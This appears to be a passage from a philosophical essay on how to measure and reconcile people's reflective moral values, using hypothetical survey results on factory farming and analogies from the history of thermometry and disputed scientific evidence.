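On a procedural view, these doubts about hidden preferences are misplaced, because a fair process of reflection makes its result authoritative and there is no further fact to measure. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contrasts a criminal trial with a series of fair bets. A trial can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, because whether she committed the crime doesn't depend on the verdict. But if people bet freely and nobody cheats, whatever each of them ends up with is fair, and there is no correct set of winnings that the betting could have missed. On the procedural view, a deliberative poll is more like the bets than the trial.

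Validating the poll would then resemble an audit. The organisers would have to show that each side accepted the briefing as a fair statement of its case, that everyone had a chance to speak, that participants understood the question and that the ballot was secret. Luskin and colleagues found that groups did not drift towards the views of their richer or better-educated members, which ruled out one possible source of error. On a procedural view, this finding also helps to show that the poll was fair, which is part of what makes its result count. Polls that shared a slanted briefing would fail the audit even if the slant did not show up in the statistics on group behaviour.

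This view is attractive for the people who take part, but harder to extend to everyone else. Rawls pointed out that such a procedure settles the matter only if people actually carry it out. We can't call a distribution of money fair just because fair bets could have led to it. Three hundred people deliberated in Manchester in 1994, and the claim that the rest of Britain would have reached the same conclusions needs evidence, because nobody observed the rest of Britain deliberating. The same goes for a simulated informed public, in which nobody deliberates. A country could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance to let a random sample decide for it, as it does with juries, but the sample's authority would then come from the agreement.

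A purely procedural view also makes it hard to explain how someone could be wrong about her own values after a fair process. Suppose Ruth concludes at a well-run poll that there is nothing wrong with eating factory-farmed meat, and a month later, with no new information, says, "I knew that wasn't what I thought." If the organisers broke no rules, a proceduralist can say that she has changed her mind or that a longer process has replaced the shorter one, but not that the poll got her values wrong. Anyone who thinks Ruth could be right believes there was a fact about her values that the poll could have missed. A fair process among human beings might also settle what they value without settling what they owe to chickens, since chickens take no part in it.

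On this view, agreement between methods would still be useful, though it would no longer be evidence of a hidden fact. If several fair methods of reflection all led people to answer "wrong", a government could act on the public's considered view without first choosing among the methods. Similarly, it could adopt a discount rate that two panels agreed on without deciding which panel was right about future people.

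## What would it mean if the methods systematically disagreed?

Suppose that 40 per cent of people in the twenty-question study's baseline surveys said that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.

| Method | Share saying "wrong" |
|---|---|
| Argument exposure | 44% |
| Retrospective measure | 47% |
| Deliberative poll | 52% |
| Expert panel | 70% |

All four figures are above 40 per cent, so the methods agree on which way reflection moves people, but not on how far or on whether a majority would end up saying "wrong".

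### Scatter or a stable pattern?

Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024), in *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, distinguish three causes of conflicting results: one-off mistakes, noise and lasting bias. All three probably contributed to a dispute that began in 1969, when the physicist Joseph Weber claimed that gravitational waves were making a large aluminium bar vibrate. He later found that his bar's vibrations often coincided with those of a bar at another university, but he had made the one-off mistake of matching recordings taken four hours apart, because the two laboratories used different time zones. Random vibration in the bars was noise, which averages out with enough data. Even so, Weber and his critics kept getting different results, and Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros think bias is the most plausible explanation for a conflict that lasts.

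The eight-point gap between the poll and the written arguments is about three times its standard error, so sampling error probably didn't cause it, but a confusing sentence in one booklet could have. To find out whether the methods differ consistently, the organisers have to look at all 20 questions.

Suppose the experts are further from their baseline than the poll's participants are from theirs on 15 of the 20 questions. If both groups were equally likely to be further away, the experts would be further away on 15 or more questions only 2 per cent of the time. But small samples tend to be further from the true figure than large ones, and most questions have 60 experts and 240 poll participants. If reflection changed nobody's mind, sampling error alone would put the experts further from their baseline on about two thirds of the questions on average, and on 15 or more questions about 30 per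 cent of the time.

The organisers can avoid this problem by choosing a direction for each question before they compare the two methods. For example, if the written arguments moved people towards "not wrong" on zoos, the organisers would measure how far the panel and the poll each moved in that direction, and count any movement the other way as negative. Sampling error would then favour neither method, and 15 questions out of 20 would be fairly good evidence of a stable pattern.

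### One method may be biased

If a method is biased, its result should change when researchers alter a feature that ought not to matter. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros recommend tracing every step from the raw data to the conclusion. In the dispute over gravitational waves, the laboratories differed in how they detected vibrations, what their bars were made of, which electronics they used, and how they picked out a signal. Any of these differences could have caused the conflict.

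Psychologists had a similar dispute about whether words can affect behaviour without people noticing. In 1996, John Bargh and his colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after making sentences from words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo". Stéphane Doyen's group repeated the experiment with twice as many participants, infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and experimenters who did not know its purpose. The group did not find the effect, and suggested that it appeared only when experimenters knew which words each participant had seen.

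The organisers of the factory-farming study could check the deliberative poll in the same way, by hiring moderators who don't know what the study is for. If the share saying "wrong" fell from 52 to 45 per cent, the original moderators probably caused most of the gap between the poll and the written arguments. The organisers could also look for records of what the panel's members thought as students. If 65 per cent of them said "wrong" before they had studied any ethics, most of the difference between the panel and the public would come from who joined the profession.

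The organisers can't judge a method by whether it gives the answer they expected. A vegetarian who trusts the panel because 70 per cent of it said "wrong" hasn't tested it, and neither has a farmer who distrusts it for the same reason. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circularity the experimenter's regress. In the case he studied, physicists needed a working detector to find out whether gravitational waves existed, but they disagreed about whether a working detector would find any.

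### Some methods may supply more reflection than others

An afternoon of reading, a weekend of discussion and a career in ethics might all shift people's views in the same direction, with the experts' views shifting furthest. The figures of 44, 52 and 70 per cent fit this explanation. If it is right, then on the other 19 questions the panel should also usually differ from baseline opinion in the same direction as the poll, but by more.

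A stronger test would be to give people more reflection and see whether they approach the experts. Suppose the poll's participants come back for three more weekends, and the share saying "wrong" rises from 52 to 56, 59 and 61.25 per cent. The rises are 4, 3 and 2.25 points, each three quarters of the one before. If that continued indefinitely, the total rise would be

4 / (1 − 0.75) = 16 points,

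so the share would level off at 68 per cent, close to the panel's 70. But the estimate depends heavily on how quickly the rises shrink. If each were half the one before, the share would level off at 60 per cent. After only three extra weekends, sampling error could make it hard to tell which was happening.

A slanted briefing could produce the same curve if participants absorbed more of it each time, so teams with opposing views should keep supplying the materials. The retrospective measure also fits this explanation less well, because only 47 per cent of those participants preferred the answer "wrong" even though they had three years to think. Perhaps few of them came across new arguments in that time.

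### The methods may idealise in different ways

Suppose instead that extra weekends leave the poll at 53 per cent, while months of private reading leave another group at 45 per cent. Both results stay the same when the organisers change the moderators and the briefing. More reflection isn't bringing the results closer together, and nobody can find a fault in either method. The poll may be measuring what people think after reasoning together, and the private reading what they think after reasoning alone.

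Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros describe a similar possibility in the dispute about words and walking. Bargh could accept that Doyen's group ran its experiment properly but argue that it answered a different question from his. Such a dispute may end when researchers replace one vague question with several precise ones. In the factory-farming study, they could randomly assign people to read, to discuss, or to do both. If adding discussion to the reading raised the share saying "wrong" from 45 to 53 per cent, discussion would explain the gap. It would still be an open question whether people should discuss an issue before we call their view reflective.

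Some philosophers define what is good for a person as what that person would want under better conditions. They have to say which conditions are better, and why, and David Enoch argues in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that they have no good answer. Sobel explains Enoch's challenge in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) with the example of a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no reason to distrust it. Similarly, if things are good for Ruth because she wants them, it isn't obvious why her informed wants should count for more than her present ones. Saying that her informed wants are a more accurate guide to what is good for her treats the good as independent of her wants, which these theories deny.

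Sobel replies that information lets a person respond to what an option is really like. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best might rinse her mouth between flavours so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't affect her judgment. Rinsing improves the test even though which flavour is best for her depends only on what she likes. Enoch rejected this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already conceded that his argument has less force against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value instead of describing it.

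Sobel was writing about what is good for a person, but his answer also helps somewhat with factory farming. It supports telling Ruth how broiler chickens live, because otherwise she doesn't know what she is judging. It gives less support to a weekend of discussion or thirty years of teaching ethics, except where these help her understand what factory farming involves. His answer could therefore justify preferring one method to another, but it doesn't settle how much weight an informed person should give to suffering relative to cheap food.

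Even complete information may not produce a single ideal judge. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), Sobel argued that one person can't know at first hand what every possible life is like, because how some lives feel depends partly on not knowing the alternatives. Ruth, for example, can't both know all about broiler sheds and experience a chicken dinner as someone who has never thought about them. Rosati similarly objects that an adviser who could appreciate every life from the inside would have no settled personality. If they are right, an ethicist and a woman looking back on five years without meat could each understand something the other doesn't, and more study wouldn't combine their views into one.

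The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is drawn to theories of this kind but doubts they can identify one authoritative version of a person. He imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This other self wants to fill the world with intricate machines doing something the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand, and says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether the other self has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

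Another of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would think it had shown her a better way to live. Carlsmith concludes that we can choose how much authority to give our various hypothetical selves, but none of them can choose for us. Someone choosing between the poll's 53 per cent and the readers' 45 would be in a similar position.

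### The starting point may matter

Two people can hear the same arguments and reach different conclusions because they heard them in a different order. To test for this, the organisers could give two random groups the same twenty arguments in opposite orders. Suppose 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other then say "wrong", and everyone can return to the arguments whenever they like for the next six months. If the figures move to 51 and 49 per cent, the effect of the order was mostly temporary. If they are still 54 and 46 per cent, and hardly anyone is still changing their mind, the conclusions people reach after reflection may depend on the order in which they first heard the arguments.

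A simple model called Pólya's urn shows how views could settle without there being one right place to settle. A bag starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it goes back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls changes a lot at first and then less and less. A second run will probably settle at a different share, because the first few draws affect all the later ones. Every final share is equally likely. Ruth's reflection could work a little like this if accepting one argument about suffering made her more receptive to the next. Asking her the same question year after year would then show that her view had settled, but not that it would have settled in the same place if she had accepted different arguments early on.

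In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith holds that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. He expects that fully rational people would all want the same things done in the same circumstances, and holds that if they wouldn't, there would be no such reasons. He is encouraged that argument has helped to settle past moral disagreements, such as the one over slavery.

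Jaffro's *Are moral reasons response-dependent?* objects to comparing moral judgment with seeing a colour, as some defenders of response-dependence do. A responsible person judges what is desirable in light of many moral considerations, whereas someone who sees red is just responding to what is in front of her. People could weigh those considerations differently, so it is less obvious that ideal conditions would lead everyone to the same answer.

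A lasting eight-point gap between the two groups would be some evidence against convergence. Smith could reply that six months and twenty arguments don't make anyone fully rational. That reply is fair, but it would apply to any study researchers could run, so it would also mean that agreement among real people provides little support for his view.

### People's reflective values may differ

Ruth might conclude "wrong" and her brother "not wrong" regardless of the order in which they heard the arguments. Then neither the method nor the order would explain their disagreement, and they would have different reflective values. David Lewis allowed for this possibility in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which include imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. But he accepted that people's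 dispositions might differ, so something could be a value for one group and not for another.

Differences between people can look like differences between methods when the methods involve different people. Suppose that after reflection, by whatever method, 75 per cent of people who care a lot about animals say "wrong", compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. If 90 per cent of the panel care a lot about animals, we would expect

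0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 30 = 70.5 per cent

of its members to say "wrong". If 40 per cent of the public care a lot, the figure for the public would be

0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 30 = 48 per cent.

The panel would then be more than 20 points above the public, even though both methods had worked perfectly. The organisers could check this explanation by comparing people with similar concerns, provided they measured those concerns before anyone began to reflect. If the gap between methods disappeared within each group, the explanation would look right. But it couldn't explain the gap between the written arguments and the poll, because the organisers assigned people to those two at random.

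More than one explanation may be true. For example, differences in concern for animals might account for 12 of the 18 points between the poll and the panel, and the experts' extra years of reflection might account for the other 6.

### How physicists chose a thermometer

Even after all these tests, the organisers might still have methods that disagree and no correct answer to check them against. Physicists once had this problem with thermometers, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives an example in which makers marked every thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal degrees. But when a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol one read 44°C and a water one 26°C. Physicists couldn't find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature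 without already knowing the true temperature.

In the eighteenth century, the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to calculate the true temperature by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points, for instance, should end up halfway between. On his scale, which ran from 0 to 80, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 when the calculated value was 40, and an alcohol one read 33.7. He concluded that mercury was the best liquid for thermometers. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, and the chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption. A researcher who tested a deliberative poll against her own theory of good reflection would have the same difficulty with anyone who rejected the theory.

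In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. When his air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of glass read 360.5°C and one made of another kind read 354°C. In tests up to 340°C, two air thermometers containing air at different densities never differed by more than about 0.3°C. Regnault therefore chose air for measuring high temperatures. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) that Regnault had shown air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, but hadn't proved they were correct. According to NYU, he also hadn't shown that air expands evenly with temperature.

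The organisers of the factory-farming study could copy Regnault by running each method four times, with different moderators or interfaces, recruiters and briefing writers. Suppose the four polls give 50, 52, 53 and 53 per cent, and the four argument-exposure studies give 36, 41, 46 and 53 per cent. The averages are still 52 and 44, but the poll results vary by only 3 points, compared with 17 for the argument-exposure studies. By Regnault's standard, which can be applied without knowing the right answer, the poll is the better instrument.

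Consistency is easier to get with values than with temperature, though. Telephone surveys run by different companies might agree to within a point or two, because none of them changes anybody's mind. They would meet Regnault's standard better than the deliberative poll, but they only measure baseline opinion. A thermometer with a stuck needle would also give consistent readings, but Regnault could see that his thermometers responded to heat. The poll's organisers would have to show separately that their method responds to good arguments, and people disagree about which arguments are good.

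Researchers would also have to decide which differences between methods shouldn't affect the result. This was easier with thermometers, because nobody thought that an oven's temperature depended on the glass in the thermometer. But suppose the share of people who call broiler farming wrong rises by 10 percentage points when they are shown footage from a broiler shed. Some will say that the footage distorted their judgment, and others that it informed it.

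Regnault's test also assumes that there is a single correct value. Chang calls this the principle of single value: a real physical property can have only one definite value in a given situation. He thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove it, but physicists had good reason to rely on it. For reflective values, the principle is one of the things in dispute. If reflection depends on its starting point, or if different idealisations are equally good, there may be several correct answers about what Ruth would think.

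Regnault was lucky, too, that one type of thermometer clearly did best. NYU points out that several types might each have given consistent readings but disagreed with one another, or that no type might have been consistent. The first possibility seems quite likely for an expert panel and a deliberative poll. Regnault himself found some disagreement of this kind. A thermometer containing a different gas differed from his air thermometer by almost 3°C at about 320°C.

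Physicists later found a reason to trust air thermometers other than their consistency. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used a theory of heat and work to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits him and James Joule with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with this scale. There is no comparable theory of reflection that we could use to check whether 52 per cent was close to the right answer.

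### Is agreement any use when the evidence conflicts?

In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) thinks philosophers have overrated agreement between methods because they mostly study cases where it occurred, such as Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number. He argues that independent methods usually conflict, and that the advice to look for agreement is then "worse than useless" because using several methods created the conflict.

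Stegenga's main example is influenza. In 2009, many doctors believed the virus spread only through close contact, because outbreaks didn't spread over long distances as outbreaks of airborne viruses do. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air, citing mathematical models and a case in which one passenger infected many others on a grounded aeroplane. Health departments had to decide whether to give nurses cheap surgical masks or expensive fitted ones. A 2007 British guideline appealed to the "balance of evidence", but according to Stegenga it didn't explain how its writers had balanced the studies.

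Some of the conflicts Stegenga describes are direct contradictions, while others are between results that researchers can't easily compare. The poll's 52 per cent and the panel's 70 per cent are at least answers to the same question in the same units. If the retrospective study had reported an average regret score of 25 among people who gave up meat, the organisers would need several more assumptions to tell whether that agreed with either figure.

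*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (Hey, 2015), a reply to Stegenga that draws lessons from clinical research, treats agreement as an aim of inquiry. On this view, a conflict between methods is a reason to find out why they differ. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros also think conflict can be productive, because a failed replication draws attention and money to a problem. For instance, the gap between the written arguments and the poll would give researchers a reason to test the effect of discussion, which they might not have thought to do if both methods had given 50 per cent.

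Each position seems right for a different situation. Researchers with five years of funding can follow Hey's advice. Stegenga's complaint still applies to a health department that has to order masks this week, because it could know which study to do next and still not know which masks to buy.

### Deciding before the conflict is resolved

Suppose a city council has to sign a new contract for school meals this month. The councillors have agreed to stop buying factory-farmed meat if they think most residents would say, after reflection, that eating it is wrong. They have the four original results and no time for another study.

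The simplest rule is to average them:

(44 + 47 + 52 + 70) / 4 = 53.25 per cent.

With an average of 53.25 per cent, the council would stop buying the meat. But if the panel's figure were 20 points too high, correcting it would lower the average to 48.25 per cent and reverse the decision. The average also depends on which studies someone happened to commission, since a second panel with the same result would raise it to 56.6 per cent. And if the methods represent different idealisations, the average may not match the result of any actual process of reflection.

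An obvious improvement is to give more weight to more reliable methods. Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, defends weighting against Stegenga's doubts about combining different kinds of evidence. He points out that excluding evidence already means giving it a weight of zero. In his example, three kinds of evidence give scores to three hypotheses. With equal weights, the hypotheses total 1.1, 1.9 and 1.3, so the second is ahead. If the third kind of evidence is ten times as reliable as the others and is weighted accordingly, the third hypothesis scores 1.03 and neither of the others scores more than 0.2.

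Lehtinen accepts that there is no formula for choosing the weights, and the council's decision depends on them. If the councillors weight the methods by number of participants, the result is 49.4 per cent and they keep buying the meat. But a large sample reduces sampling error, not bias. If they instead give the poll a weight of 0.4, the written arguments 0.3, the retrospective measure 0.2 and the panel 0.1, the result is 50.4 per cent and they stop. Both sets of weights look reasonable, and the councillors have no known answers to test them against.

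Choosing one method on principle avoids the need for weights. A councillor who thinks that residents should settle the matter by reasoning together, as on the procedural view, would choose the poll. Its result is 52 per cent, so the council would stop buying the meat. The drawback is that no other method can then correct errors in the poll. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from 48 to 56 per cent. Councillors could also pick their principle to suit the result, with vegetarians preferring the panel and farmers the written arguments, so they should choose the method before they see any figures.

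The most cautious rule is to accept only what all four methods support. They all indicate that more residents would say "wrong" after reflection than say so now, but two of them put the share below half. The council would therefore keep buying the meat, though it might add a daily vegetarian meal. This rule doesn't depend on weights or on a choice between idealisations. But it lets one bad method keep the meat on the menu even if most residents would reject it on reflection, and this becomes more likely as the council consults more methods. If most residents really would say "wrong", and each method has an independent 80 per cent chance of showing it, four methods would all show it 41 per cent of the time, and eight only 17 per cent.

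The best rule depends on why the methods disagree. The council should give the panel's high figure a lot of weight if it is high because the experts have reflected more, but little if it is high because of who becomes an ethicist. Averaging makes most sense when the errors are random, and choosing on principle when the methods idealise in different ways. If people's reflective values differ, the council should ignore the panel and estimate how residents would divide.

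If the councillors can't tell which explanation is right, they could sign a contract for one year instead of five. That might cost more per meal, but it would limit the harm from a wrong decision and give researchers time to find out whether the poll's moderators influenced its result.
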